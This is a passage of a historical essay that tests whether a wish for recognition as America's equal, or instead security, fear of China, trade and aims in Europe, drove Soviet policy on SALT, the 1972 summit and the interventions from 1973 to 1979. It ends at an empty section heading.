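Kathryn Stoner, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks Radchenko pays too much attention to leaders' personalities and too little to the system around them. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and Brezhnev was only first among equals. Khrushchev may have taken some of his risks abroad to save his position at home, which a desire for recognition would not explain. Stoner also asks why Moscow supported liberation movements in poor former colonies, where it had little to gain in resources or territory, if its leaders did not believe communism was a better path.

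Carol Saivetz of MIT finds it striking that Soviet leaders used Marxist terms with one another when they discussed Afghanistan and Poland. She suggests that this language began as "window dressing" for practical aims and became part of how they thought. Mark Pomar, formerly of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, objects that Radchenko hardly mentions Soviet dissidents. Pomar considers human rights central to the U.S.-Soviet relationship and one of the main reasons détente failed.

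Radchenko replies that he never denied Soviet leaders had a worldview, only that Marxism-Leninism covered all of it. Their thinking also included imperial habits and racial stereotypes that official doctrine rejected. He also does not think historians can separate ideology from security. Moscow might have wanted client states on its borders to protect a communist regime, or imposed communism on its neighbours to keep its borders safe. As for the former colonies, he points out that Russian mercenaries are active in Africa today without any communist model to promote. This shows that great powers can compete in poor countries without an ideology, but not that the Soviet Union did.

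In 1994 Yegor Ligachev, a hard-line member of the Politburo under Gorbachev, told Pomar that the leadership had argued heatedly over how human rights, censorship and foreign broadcasts affected the country's image. In their criticism of Radchenko, Pomar and colleagues cite this as proof that Western ideas had influence. The account also fits Radchenko's view, because leaders who argue about their country's image are concerned with recognition. Radchenko says the Kremlin resented American lectures on human rights as a claim to a higher moral rank.

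Gorbachev is the hardest case for Radchenko's argument. Stoner points out that he gave up the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and signed arms agreements that limited Soviet power, which would be strange if he was pursuing equality with the United States. She thinks he wanted to improve life at home and needed security abroad to do that. Radchenko answers that Gorbachev also sought greatness, as a moral leader with a working economy, and was trying to close the gap between his country's image and its shabby reality.

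This answer may be right, but it weakens the thesis. If seeking partnership, threatening war and withdrawing from an empire can all count as a search for recognition, it is hard to name any Soviet policy that would count against the thesis. Radchenko accepts that events have several causes, and his evidence makes it very likely that the wish for recognition was one of them. But because that wish can lead to such different policies, a negotiator cannot infer from it what a Soviet leader would have given up to satisfy it.

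### Zubok's Brezhnev

The historian Vladislav Zubok gives a different picture of Brezhnev, which Stackhouse (2013) summarizes in *Détente or Razryadka*, a dissertation on Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin. In this account, the Second World War convinced Brezhnev that the country must avoid another war at all costs. But he also presided over a military build-up that began soon after he took power in 1964 and pleased the hard-liners who distrusted détente and still held a majority in the Politburo. Zubok (2008), in *The Soviet Union and detente of the 1970s*, argues that Soviet behaviour in those years was never a consistent policy and grew out of the conservative, ideological character of Brezhnev's regime.

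Brezhnev feared war enough to have a reason to limit missiles even if nobody called the Soviet Union an equal. Zubok's account also helps explain how he could seek both peace and more weapons, since the build-up protected him from colleagues who might otherwise have accused him of weakness.

American recognition could have protected Brezhnev in a similar way. Stackhouse lists respect as a co-equal superpower, along with arms control and trade, among the things the Soviets meant by *razryadka*, their word for détente. He thinks Americans had almost certainly regarded the Soviet Union as a superpower since the 1950s, but that Soviet leaders may not have believed it until détente. He also cites the journalist Robert Kaiser, who saw détente as proof to Moscow that the balance of power had moved in its favour. Brezhnev could have used that proof to show a sceptical Politburo that he was negotiating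 from strength, even if he cared little for American esteem.

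## Recognition weighed against security, China and trade

Soviet leaders' decisions are better evidence of their main aim than their statements, which do not show whether they mainly wanted rank, security, loans or help against Beijing. These aims sometimes called for different actions. For example, if Soviet leaders mainly feared American missile defences, they would ask for limits on those first, whereas if they mainly wanted credits, they would refuse to sign anything before receiving them.

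| Motive | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of American missile defence | Moscow asks for limits on defences first and treats a missile freeze as the price | It did both |
| Cost of the arms race | Spending on missiles slows after the agreements | New missiles followed |
| Fear of China | Moscow hurries once Washington and Beijing draw together | It did |
| Grain, credits and technology | Missile limits wait for a trade agreement | Moscow signed the limits first |
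| European settlement | Moscow ties the summit to Berlin and avoids a crisis while West Germany is ratifying its treaties | It did both |
| Recognition | Moscow gives up something of military value for equal treatment | Hard to find in 1972, more plausible in 1974 |

### Missile defence and the cost of the arms race

Soviet conduct in the arms talks best fits a fear of missile defence. According to the State Department history *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), Moscow had wanted to limit defences first, and the Nixon administration regarded its agreement in May 1971 to freeze missiles at the same time as a considerable concession. Moscow accepted the freeze to get the limits on defences, which it wanted more.

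Soviet planners had good reason to want the treaty. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop what *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) calls a "ragged retaliatory" blow from the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike. The United States was deploying MIRVs, which might one day threaten Soviet silos, and planning a defence that could have stopped the surviving missiles. Congress was reluctant to pay for that defence, but Moscow could not be sure it would stay reluctant.

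Shevchenko, the Soviet defector, wrote that a new generation of Soviet military leaders saw SALT as a way to spend less on strategic weapons and gain a "breathing space" in which to narrow the technological gap. Sonnenfeldt, who attended the summit as Kissinger's adviser, pointed out that Soviet arms spending never levelled off. Wolfe (1971), in *Soviet Interests in SALT*, a RAND Corporation study written midway through the talks, judged that economic pressure had helped persuade Moscow to negotiate but had not been the main influence on its strategic policy. Soviet leaders may have wanted to avoid the expense of a missile defence race against a richer country without wanting a smaller military budget.

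### A summit with a price

Soviet leaders stalled for more than a year after Nixon began to want a summit, which suggests that they did not want the recognition a presidential visit would bring above all else. Dobrynin had hinted at a summit in February 1969 and mentioned it again in January 1970, when Kissinger discouraged him. Nixon began to want one himself after the invasion of Cambodia that April damaged his popularity. During the delay, Dobrynin kept bringing up the Middle East, SALT, Southeast Asia and a conference on European security, and Kissinger concluded that progress on these was the Soviet condition for a summit.

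Berlin soon became the most important item. In a February 1971 cable summarized by the National Security Archive (2007), Dobrynin reported that Nixon's chief goal was a summit with an arms agreement in hand, and that Moscow cared more about Berlin than the White House did. He reasoned that if Nixon was too negative in the Berlin talks, it would be harder to get Soviet consent to a summit. Soviet leaders were willing to risk losing an early summit for the sake of Berlin. The delay does not prove that they cared little about the visit, since they may have hidden their eagerness.

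The European settlement they wanted included West Germany's 1970 treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, which accepted the borders left by the Second World War, and an agreement on access to West Berlin, which the four occupying powers were negotiating. Moscow also wanted a conference at which all of Europe would endorse the result. These aims served Soviet security by protecting control of Eastern Europe, but they also involved recognition. In the roundtable by Pomar and colleagues, Pomar describes Western acceptance of Soviet rule there as so important to Brezhnev that he made the 1975 Helsinki accords a high priority despite their human-rights provisions. However, accepting what the Soviet Union could keep was different from recognizing it as an equal.

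### The opening to China

In July 1971 Nixon revealed that Kissinger had been to Beijing, and within weeks Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow. Shevchenko, Sonnenfeldt and Kissinger all thought the opening to China had done much to hasten the summit. Kissinger and Sonnenfeldt had worked for Nixon, so they had some reason to credit his opening to China, but the timing supports their view.

Dobrynin gave Kissinger a different account. According to the Office of the Historian, he called the Beijing trip a pity because he was certain that Moscow would have issued a summit invitation within five days of a preliminary agreement on Berlin. He had a reason to say this, since he had advised his government soon after Nixon's announcement to give Washington no grounds for thinking that "we might make concessions under the influence of the 'Chinese' factor". He may also have been right, because Moscow had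 been linking the summit to Berlin for months.

China also influenced what Moscow asked for. In June 1970 Soviet delegates in Vienna informally proposed an agreement on preventing accidental wars. In practice it would have been directed against China, and Nixon rejected it. In 1973 Brezhnev tried to draw Nixon into an implied alliance against Beijing. Soviet leaders brought up China at all six summits between 1972 and 1979.

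Fear of China explains the terms of SALT less well. A government preoccupied with China's small nuclear force would have wanted to keep the right to defend many cities against it, but Moscow agreed to limit its missile defenses to the capital and one missile field.

### Gas, hard currency and pride

On 8 April 1972, six weeks before the summit, the Politburo discussed a draft trade agreement with the United States. Anatoly Chernyaev, then deputy head of the Central Committee's International Department, recorded the exchange in his diary, reproduced in *Anatoly Chernyaev's 1972 diary (2)* (2025). Podgorny objected to letting foreigners build gas and oil pipelines. He said it looked as if the leadership planned to sell off all of Siberia, and that "it makes us look technologically helpless".

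When Brezhnev asked him to explain, Nikolai Baibakov, the head of the state planning agency, said the country had nothing to sell for hard currency except timber and pulp, which it sold at a large loss, and that relying on gold would be dangerous. He said the Americans needed gas and were offering to build a pipeline from the Vilyui fields in eastern Siberia to the port of Magadan. They would supply all the equipment, and the project would pay for itself in seven years. If Moscow refused, it could not develop those fields for at least 30 years. Soviet engineers knew how to lay the pipe but had no metal to make it from.

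Podgorny then warned that strong winds would topple the oil rigs Japan proposed to build off the Pacific island of Sakhalin. Baibakov answered that the winds were in the north of the island and that the Japanese did not seem to mind them.

Podgorny's first objection was about status, and Baibakov answered with figures on currency and steel. Chernyaev clearly sided with Baibakov, and his entry does not give the outcome of a vote. Still, the exchange is a rare case in which a Politburo member appealed to national dignity and Brezhnev turned to someone who would make the case on the balance of payments. Soviet officials continued to seek the deal.

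Trade did not decide the missile agreements, though. In January 1972 Brezhnev wrote to Nixon asking for "positive decisions" on trade at the summit, and Dobrynin said the Kremlin was "eager" to sign a trade agreement there. Kissinger regarded most economic dealings as favours to Moscow and left them until last, so Brezhnev signed the missile limits without a trade agreement, though he could reasonably expect one to follow. By October the United States had extended credit for huge Soviet purchases of grain and signed a trade agreement.

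The trade agreement collapsed in January 1975, when Moscow rejected the emigration conditions Congress had attached to it. Soviet negotiators still spent four more years working on a second SALT treaty. They would have had much less reason to do so if they had accepted missile limits mainly to get credits.

### Why Moscow received Nixon after Haiphong

On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour, through which much of North Vietnam's Soviet equipment arrived. Three days earlier, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, had reported that Nixon's wish for a productive summit was restraining him from any particularly serious military action. Dobrynin thought this gave Moscow influence over Nixon, but the mining would test how much influence the summit gave Nixon over Moscow.

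The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), finished while Nixon was still in Moscow, reconstructs the Soviet reaction. In its account, Soviet leaders at first kept preparing for the summit but avoided committing themselves. A Soviet statement of 11 May promised no particular action. That day Nixon received the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, who answered reporters' questions about the summit with "Was there any doubt?" But Politburo member Aleksandr Shelepin postponed a trip to Norway, citing "unforeseen circumstances", and the Soviet navy made the first moves towards a show of force in the Gulf of Tonkin.

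Meanwhile the West German parliament was about to vote on the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw. The CIA thought Brezhnev had staked even more prestige on the treaties than on the summit. On 9 May Valentin Falin, the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, appeared to reverse Moscow's position on a parliamentary resolution about them, and the vote was postponed by a week. Falin later blamed confusion in Moscow over Vietnam.

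The analysts dated the main decision to about 15 May. That day *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported American preparations for the trip after a month without commentary on the summit, and the West German opposition's executive committee agreed to support the resolution. The West German parliament passed the treaties on 17 May. On 19 May Brezhnev asked the party's Central Committee to endorse his foreign policy. The analysts noted that he had filled the list of speakers with supporters and political nonentities. Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader and Brezhnev's most outspoken critic, would normally have spoken but did not. The leadership announced his demotion on 21 May, the day before Nixon landed.

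Brezhnev probably needed allies to do this. The CIA named Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, and thought Brezhnev was now somewhat indebted to both. If so, he began the final talks on missile limits owing something to Grechko, who headed the armed forces.

Shevchenko's claim that the leadership never seriously considered cancelling is hard to reconcile with all this activity. However, the CIA had no minutes of the discussions and inferred the crisis from newspapers, travel and attendance at ceremonies. Brezhnev told Nixon on 22 May that continuing with the summit had not been easy, but saying so could also have helped him win concessions. Perhaps Brezhnev never intended to cancel but could not be sure his colleagues would let him go ahead.

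A desire for **recognition** could have led Brezhnev either to receive Nixon in 1972 or to cancel the summit. Shortly before the visit, Nixon had mined a port that Soviet ships used in an allied country. Khrushchev had broken up the 1960 Paris summit over an American spy plane, and a leader concerned above all with his country's dignity might have done the same in 1972. Status explains Brezhnev's decision only if he expected the visit to bring more standing than the mining had taken away. He may have expected this, but we cannot infer it from his decision to receive Nixon, because several other motives would have led him to do the same.

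Considerations about **China** all favoured holding the summit. In a conversation published by the Nixon Foundation, Brezhnev had told Kissinger in April that cancelling would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese". Mao Zedong had already had his summit with Nixon, so cancelling would leave the United States on working terms with China while it quarrelled with the Soviet Union.

**Soviet aims in Europe** explain Moscow's caution until 17 May, since a confrontation with Washington could have lost the treaties votes in Bonn. They explain less well why Brezhnev didn't cancel the summit in the following five days, when he could have done so without endangering ratification. But he still wanted American agreement to a European security conference, which Nixon gave in principle at their first meeting.

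The delegations could have finished the missile agreements later, so the agreements alone did not require a summit that month. But waiting was risky because an American election was due in November. Trade gave Soviet leaders another reason to go ahead, since the American agenda for Moscow included grain sales, lower tariffs and Siberian gas.

Loyalty to North Vietnam was the main reason to cancel the summit, but by 1972 it was a weak reason for some around Brezhnev. Chernyaev (2012), in *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972*, described the communist movement as "nothing more than an ideological addendum to our foreign policy", although his own job was managing relations with its parties. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the leadership did not want to give Hanoi a veto over relations with the United States. That concern was partly about rank, since letting a small client decide whom it could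 meet would make the Soviet Union look less like a superpower. But Soviet concerns about China and Europe explain the decision with fewer assumptions.

### Who set the limits

Soviet negotiators knew surprisingly little about the weapons. At a 1994 conference in Georgia, Dobrynin said that Soviet diplomats, including top ambassadors, did not know their own country's military doctrine (*SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, transcribed by Savranskaya and Welch). What they knew about nuclear war came from American sources. The Soviet side never mentioned a figure for its own forces and waited for the Americans to supply one.

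Dobrynin also said, while admitting that he was exaggerating, that when the Americans had more of something, Soviet negotiators simply insisted on reaching the same level and refused to move. His account offers a more practical explanation for some of the Soviet talk about equality. A diplomat who cannot discuss what the numbers are for can still easily demand equal ones, whether or not his government cares about rank.

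The officials who did know about the weapons ranked above the diplomats. *The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995) describes a Politburo commission that supervised the negotiations from 1969, with an interagency working group beneath it. Both authors took part in this system until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The commission was named after the five bodies behind it: the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the party's Central Committee and the commission that ran the arms industry. The officials who built and operated the missiles therefore helped set the Soviet negotiating position. They were unlikely to approve a limit that stopped a programme they valued, however much Brezhnev wanted a successful summit.

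### What the limits cost

The Interim Agreement did not stop the next generation of Soviet missiles. In 1972 and 1973 the Soviet Union began flight tests of three new ICBMs, known in the West as the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and it was deploying all three by 1975. The SS-17 could carry four independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), the SS-19 six and the SS-18 eight or more. The SS-19 was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced. American negotiators had tried to prevent such replacements, but the Soviet delegation refused to agree on a precise definition of a "heavy" missile.

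The Soviet navy also modernized, with new Delta-class submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. That weakened Moscow's argument that it needed extra submarines to make up for its lack of overseas bases.

Dobrynin was at first worried about the submarine freeze, and in early 1972 he asked Kissinger whether it was meant to stop a Soviet programme already under way while the United States prepared its new Trident submarine, which would be ready just after the freeze expired. In mid-March Kissinger suggested that the Soviets might have submarines in the "middle 50s", against 41 for the United States, if they traded in old land-based missiles. Dobrynin then said he could not understand why the Americans were so eager for such an unequal agreement. "There must be some angle," he said. "What is it?" His question suggests that the Soviet government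 was not making a large sacrifice.

The freeze did restrict Soviet forces somewhat. Moscow could not dig new silos, and it had to retire old ICBM launchers to reach its submarine ceiling, though most of the missiles they held were obsolete. From the late 1970s the navy also removed the missile tubes from some of its Yankee-class submarines, many of them only about ten years old, to make room under the ceiling for newer boats. These were useful weapons, and the Soviet Union might well have kept them without the agreement.

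Moscow gave up the option of building a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union had built only a limited defence of its capital, and even that would have had trouble with a large American attack using MIRVs. In return, it prevented a missile defence race in which the Americans had better technology and more money. This part of SALT probably improved Soviet security, even without counting recognition.

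### Would Moscow have signed anyway?

Moscow obtained the missile-defence treaty it had sought, kept its new missiles and gave up mostly old launchers. The security benefits alone therefore probably outweighed the military concessions. If so, recognition did not change Moscow's decision, and Moscow may have valued the Basic Principles highly without conceding anything for them.

The timing supports this. Moscow made its most important concession, linking the missile freeze to the treaty on defences, in May 1971, almost a year before Brezhnev gave Kissinger a draft declaration. Brezhnev made two other concessions in April 1972, during the same visit in which Kissinger assured him of complete equality. He accepted a five-year freeze, after his government had first offered 18 months and then three years, and he agreed to include submarines. But he proposed the ceiling of 62 submarines in a prepared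 paper, so it probably did not result from a remark Kissinger had made a day or two earlier.

A defender of the status explanation can reply that recognition cannot be separated so sharply from the agreements. Moscow would almost certainly have refused an ABM Treaty that gave it fewer rights than the United States, even if it had no plans to use the missing ones. On this view, recognition was part of the terms, and there would have been no agreement without it. Brezhnev also had to persuade men such as Podgorny and Grechko, and equal treatment helped him present the limits as a success. If so, recognition made signing politically easier at home, even if it did not compensate the armed forces for anything.

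Events in 1977 lend this some support. That March Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, went to Moscow with proposals for much deeper cuts, and the Soviet leaders rejected them without a counter-offer. Dobrynin said at the 1994 conference that the new administration had angered them by drawing up the agenda by itself and then presenting it. "Why did we have to accept it?" he asked. He said the cuts themselves had not surprised them. Gromyko later agreed that failing to answer Vance had been a mistake. Wounded pride plausibly explains that mistake, but Moscow also had military reasons to dislike the cuts, which would have fallen heavily on large Soviet missiles.

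The reply makes a good case that disrespect could have prevented an agreement, but a weaker case that respect could win restraint Moscow would otherwise have refused. A government may insist on equal terms even for an agreement it already wants, so its insistence doesn't show that equal terms would persuade it to accept limits it opposes.

Vladivostok is a better example of restraint that security does not easily explain. In November 1974, Brezhnev dropped the demand to count the American aircraft near Soviet borders, even though the aircraft were still there. According to later Soviet recollections, he had to overrule Grechko by telephone to get the deal. The State Department historians add that Brezhnev was eager to establish contact with Ford, the new president.

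Equal totals also suited Washington. According to an official Defense Department history, the Office of the Secretary of Defense held throughout the negotiations that SALT must not codify American inferiority. By agreeing to the same overall ceiling for both countries, Brezhnev therefore gave Ford a number he could defend in Congress. Brezhnev may have valued the equal ceiling as recognition, but he also kept all his heavy missiles and a large allowance of MIRVs, so even here his gains were partly military.

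The table gives a rough judgement of how much each motive contributed to two decisions, accepting the missile limits and receiving Nixon after Haiphong.

| Motive | Accepting the missile limits | Receiving Nixon after Haiphong |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of American missile defence | Largest | Small |
| Cost of the arms race | Moderate | Small |
| Fear of China | Moderate | Largest |
| Grain, credits and technology | Small | Moderate |
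| European settlement | Small | Large |
| Recognition | Small to moderate | Moderate |

There is perhaps a four in five chance that Moscow would have accepted the same two missile agreements if the United States had refused to sign any declaration of principles. The chance would have been much lower if the treaty itself had given the Soviet Union inferior rights. Recognition counted for more in the decision to receive Nixon, because the visit conferred standing, but that is also where it is hardest to separate from concern about China. Brezhnev wanted to be Washington's equal partly so that Mao would not be, and even a leader with no vanity would have had security reasons to want that.

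## What Moscow took equality to permit, 1973 to 1979

Each government could cite a sentence in the Basic Principles to support its view of how the other should behave. When Soviet weapons or Cuban soldiers arrived in a new country, American officials cited the unilateral advantage clause and said Moscow had promised restraint. Soviet officials cited equality. The United States had sent troops to the Dominican Republic and Vietnam without asking Moscow, and it armed clients around the world, so a country with equal rights could presumably do the same.

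Moscow also took equality to mean a share in decisions, as Gromyko had told the party congress in 1971. Governments that settle regional conflicts together have to accept some of each other's wishes, a restraint that disappears if each claims the other's freedom to act alone. In 1973 Brezhnev repeatedly asked for joint decisions, but Washington refused most of these requests and put off the rest, which left Moscow with the claim to act alone.

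### The nuclear agreement and the offer at Zavidovo

In May 1973 Kissinger spent four days with Brezhnev at Zavidovo, the Politburo's hunting preserve outside Moscow. Much of their discussion was about a Soviet proposal that had begun as a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons. American negotiators turned it into the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Washington on 22 June.

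The Soviet draft would have required the two governments to consult urgently whenever relations between other countries appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. Moscow could have used that to claim a say in many quarrels to which neither superpower was a party. The signed text, the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1973), limits the duty to cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union might itself be in a nuclear war. Washington wanted this limit to avoid any impression of a "condominium", or joint rule by the two powers, according to an American commentary on the draft that Kissinger gave to Chinese diplomats on 15 May and that the CIA has since released.

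The negotiators also widened the agreement to protect China, although Brezhnev had asked for a pact under which the two powers would manage world affairs together. The Soviet draft covered nuclear war between the two signatories, and the final version adds nuclear war between either of them and any other country. Kissinger told Chinese diplomats that he wanted to oblige Moscow to consult Washington before any military action. If Moscow attacked without consulting, the United States could cite the violation as a basis for "common action" with the victim. Kissinger was trying to reassure Beijing and may have exaggerated how far he had aimed the text at Moscow, but the signed version contains all the changes he described.

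Brezhnev made a bolder proposal over a picnic lunch after a day's hunting, with only Kissinger and an interpreter present. In Kissinger's account to the Chinese, published by the Office of the Historian, Brezhnev said that the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint obligation to stop China from becoming a big nuclear power. He asked whether Washington considered China an ally. Kissinger said it was a friend, and Brezhnev replied that the Americans could have any friends they wanted, "but you and we should be partners". Kissinger answered that the United States recognized no such obligation. Before Kissinger flew home, Dobrynin told him that Brezhnev had been serious.

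A Kennan Institute essay traces the title of Radchenko's *To Run the World* to this visit. The phrase is Kissinger's interpretation of Brezhnev's words, so it may be more sweeping than anything Brezhnev said. The essay compares the offer to the Yalta conference of 1945, where the wartime allies settled the postwar order among themselves. Brezhnev was claiming that two equals could decide together which other states might become great powers. Within a week of leaving, Kissinger told the Chinese government, the target of the offer, what Brezhnev had proposed.

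### Brezhnev's warnings about the Middle East

Egypt had lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967, and its president, Anwar Sadat, was threatening to go to war to regain it. Andropov (1973), the head of the KGB, reported that spring that Moscow had sent an envoy to Sadat and to President Hafez al-Assad of Syria to discourage a war, and had warned Washington unofficially that one might come. In his June *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon that Brezhnev was worried about having to choose between abandoning the Arabs and risking a confrontation with the United States if Israel began to defeat them.

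Kissinger suggested discussing how the two countries would behave if fighting broke out, and presenting the result as a follow-on to the Basic Principles. One attraction was that Sadat would conclude neither superpower would help him. Brezhnev wanted to go further and agree on the terms of a settlement. He raised the subject late on 23 June at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California, asking for an Israeli return to the 1967 borders along with guarantees and security zones. He promised to keep the agreement secret. When the Americans resisted, he offered to drop everything except the borders.

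Ten days later, Kissinger told Israel's ambassador that the evening's discussion had become very nasty, according to the record at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. He said that Washington had afterwards sent the Soviets principles vague enough for each side to interpret differently, and that the United States had to give "the illusion of movement" until Egypt accepted something equally vague. Washington had good reasons to reject Brezhnev's terms, which would have given Egypt its main demand before negotiations began. But it was also rejecting an offer to jointly restrain a Soviet client, which was close to what Washington said the declaration required.

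Soviet restraint was incomplete too. In early October Moscow learned from Sadat and Assad that an attack was near and evacuated Soviet families from both countries, but it gave Washington no explicit warning. Quandt (2023), who worked on Nixon's National Security Council staff, judges that Brezhnev tried to warn against the war, without effect, and decided to support his Arab allies once it started.

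### The October war and the letter of 24 October

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Both superpowers were soon flying weapons to their clients, yet their officials went on using the language of the Basic Principles. A week into the war, Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin to convey the president's regrets. Dobrynin (1973) wrote in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* that Kissinger said their governments had failed to find a solution in which neither country received "unilateral advantages".

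On 20 October Kissinger flew to Moscow. While he was there, Nixon instructed him to arrange a peace settlement that the United States and the Soviet Union would enforce together. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the instruction shocked Kissinger and that he did not follow it. He negotiated only a ceasefire, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 October. He then gave Israel what the Archive calls a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire, and Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army.

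Brezhnev had sponsored the ceasefire jointly with the Americans, and an American client was now breaking it. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, which Nixon's staff received at ten in the evening on 24 October, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that both countries urgently send troops to Egypt to enforce the Security Council's decision. He wrote that he highly valued their understanding "to act jointly". If Nixon would not do so, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Brezhnev thus drew on both Soviet readings of equality, claiming a right to enforce the peace together with Washington and a right to enforce it alone if Washington declined.

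Kissinger and other senior officials, meeting without Nixon, raised the alert level of American forces worldwide. JTA's *U.S. Does Not Consider Itself in Confrontation with USSR* reported that Kissinger said the next day that the United States would not approve a joint Soviet-American force and was even more opposed to any nuclear power sending troops by itself. Brezhnev, in his reply that day, spoke of observers instead. The Security Council then set up a peacekeeping force without troops from either superpower.

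Moscow was probably not about to invade. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, later wrote that the leadership did not intend to send troops and was astonished by the alert. Russia Matters' summary of a New York Times article also attributes the episode to bad crisis management, not to a Soviet attempt to subvert American influence. Kissinger came to suspect that Brezhnev had written harshly to impress Sadat, but on the night of the alert he blamed American weakness. The notes to Brezhnev's published letter quote Kissinger telling Haig that the Soviets would not have challenged "a functioning President". Nixon was then facing possible impeachment over Watergate.

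Nixon soon half apologized. Dobrynin (1973), in *Record of a Conversation with US President R. Nixon*, reported him as saying on 30 October that the Americans had perhaps got "a little carried away". Nixon was trying to repair relations and may have been telling the ambassador what he wanted to hear.

### Shut out of the peace

In the same conversation, Nixon promised that peace negotiations would take place under joint Soviet-American auspices. He said that only Moscow and Washington could really influence the Middle East and that other countries would be "fifth wheels". He went further on 26 December, saying it would be very short-sighted for either power to try to push the other out of the region, according to *Record of a Conversation with US President, R. Nixon, 26 December 1973* (Dobrynin, 1973).

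The United States and the Soviet Union chaired an Arab-Israeli peace conference in Geneva in December 1973, which adjourned after two days. Kissinger then travelled between Middle Eastern capitals and arranged Israeli withdrawal agreements with Egypt in January 1974 and Syria in May, without Soviet participation. Between the two agreements, he visited Moscow and assured Brezhnev that Washington would carry out every understanding it had made, including those on "specific geographic areas", according to the Office of the Historian.

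Sadat wanted Moscow out as well. His envoy Ismail Fahmy told Kissinger in October that Sadat, not the Soviets, would negotiate over territory, and that Egypt would give up Soviet economic aid for American aid after a settlement. Kissinger, who relayed this to Dobrynin, had some interest in making the Egyptians look disloyal, but Sadat's later conduct supports the account. In 1976 he cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with Moscow.

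Washington could acknowledge a Soviet right to take part in the negotiations, but it could not make Egypt accept Soviet mediation, and it did not try very hard to. Winning over Egypt, the most important Arab state, was as large an advantage at Moscow's expense as any that Moscow gained at Washington's in the next six years. Americans who thought the declaration ruled out such advantages had to explain why Kissinger could pursue this one.

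### Angola

Portugal's empire collapsed after a coup in Lisbon in April 1974, and three movements fought for control of Angola before its independence in November 1975. Moscow and Havana armed the Marxist MPLA. Washington began funding a rival movement, the FNLA, in January 1975, and in July Ford approved a much larger covert programme for the FNLA and the third movement, UNITA. South Africa invaded in October to stop the MPLA. Cuba sent combat troops in November and had about 36,000 in Angola by the spring of 1976, and the MPLA won.

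Moscow claimed a right to help movements of national liberation and held that détente had never restricted it. Brezhnev told the party congress in February 1976 that détente could not abolish the laws of class struggle. Kissinger maintained that sending an expeditionary force to a distant civil war broke the promises of 1972. When he insisted on raising Angola in Moscow that January, Brezhnev told him to discuss it with Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's own adviser. Now the Soviet leader was refusing to treat a regional war as a matter for joint decision. Congress had meanwhile moved to cut off money for the American covert programme in Angola, so Washington could not outspend Moscow there either.

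Cuba apparently made the decision to send troops on its own. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in the Cuban archives, found that Fidel Castro acted in November without consulting Moscow and that Soviet aircraft began carrying his soldiers only in January. Odd Arne Westad, drawing on Soviet records, reports that Brezhnev had refused in August to transport Cuban troops. Soviet leaders could still have withheld the weapons on which the Cubans and the MPLA depended, but they chose to back the intervention, which was already succeeding.

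### Ethiopia

A revolution in 1974 brought Marxist officers to power in Ethiopia. Neighbouring Somalia was already a Soviet ally with a valuable naval base, and Moscow tried to keep both countries as allies. In March 1977 Castro proposed that they join a federation, but that July Somalia invaded the Ogaden, an Ethiopian region with a largely Somali population. Moscow stopped arming Somalia, which expelled its Soviet advisers in November. The Soviet Union then sent Ethiopia about a billion dollars' worth of weapons and transported more than 10,000 Cuban troops there. By March 1978 the Somali army had withdrawn.

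Soviet officials had a better legal case in Ethiopia than in Angola, since they were helping a recognized government repel an invasion. They also proposed mediating jointly with the United States. The Carter administration declined because this would have confirmed a Soviet role in the region. Instead, it asked Moscow for an assurance that Ethiopia would not invade Somalia in turn. Moscow gave one, and Ethiopian troops stopped at the border. This limited request produced some restraint, although Soviet leaders also had little to gain from a war that most African governments would have condemned.

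Resentment over the Middle East could also have influenced Soviet leaders. On 1 October 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on reconvening the Geneva conference, which promised to restore Moscow's role in the negotiations. Seven weeks later Sadat flew to Jerusalem, and Washington soon backed direct talks between Egypt and Israel. The large Soviet airlift to Ethiopia began at about the same time. But Moscow had agreed to arm Ethiopia months before the joint statement, and the break with Somalia, six days before Sadat's flight, gave it sufficient reason to send more.

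### Afghanistan

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978, apparently without Soviet orders, and provoked a rebellion. In March 1979, after an uprising in Herat, the Afghan leader Nur Muhammad Taraki begged Moscow for troops. The Politburo debated the request for several days and refused. Gromyko argued that an invasion would throw away what the Soviet Union had achieved in détente and arms control and hand China a gift.

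Nine months later a small group of leaders reversed the decision. By then Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, had overthrown and killed him, and the KGB suspected Amin of turning towards Washington. Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in the last week of December, killed Amin and installed a successor. Moscow claimed that the Afghan government had invited its troops under a friendship treaty, and cited the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. It did not ask Washington to share in the decision. Carter rejected the claim because the leader who had supposedly invited the troops was dead, and he asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II.

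Gromyko's objections had also lost much of their force. The SALT II treaty was already in trouble in the Senate, and on 12 December, the day the Politburo approved the operation, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe. Washington had normalized relations with Beijing in January. An invasion in March would have endangered a treaty and a summit, but by December Soviet leaders could reasonably think they had little left to lose.

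### Did recognition encourage intervention, or did exclusion provoke it?

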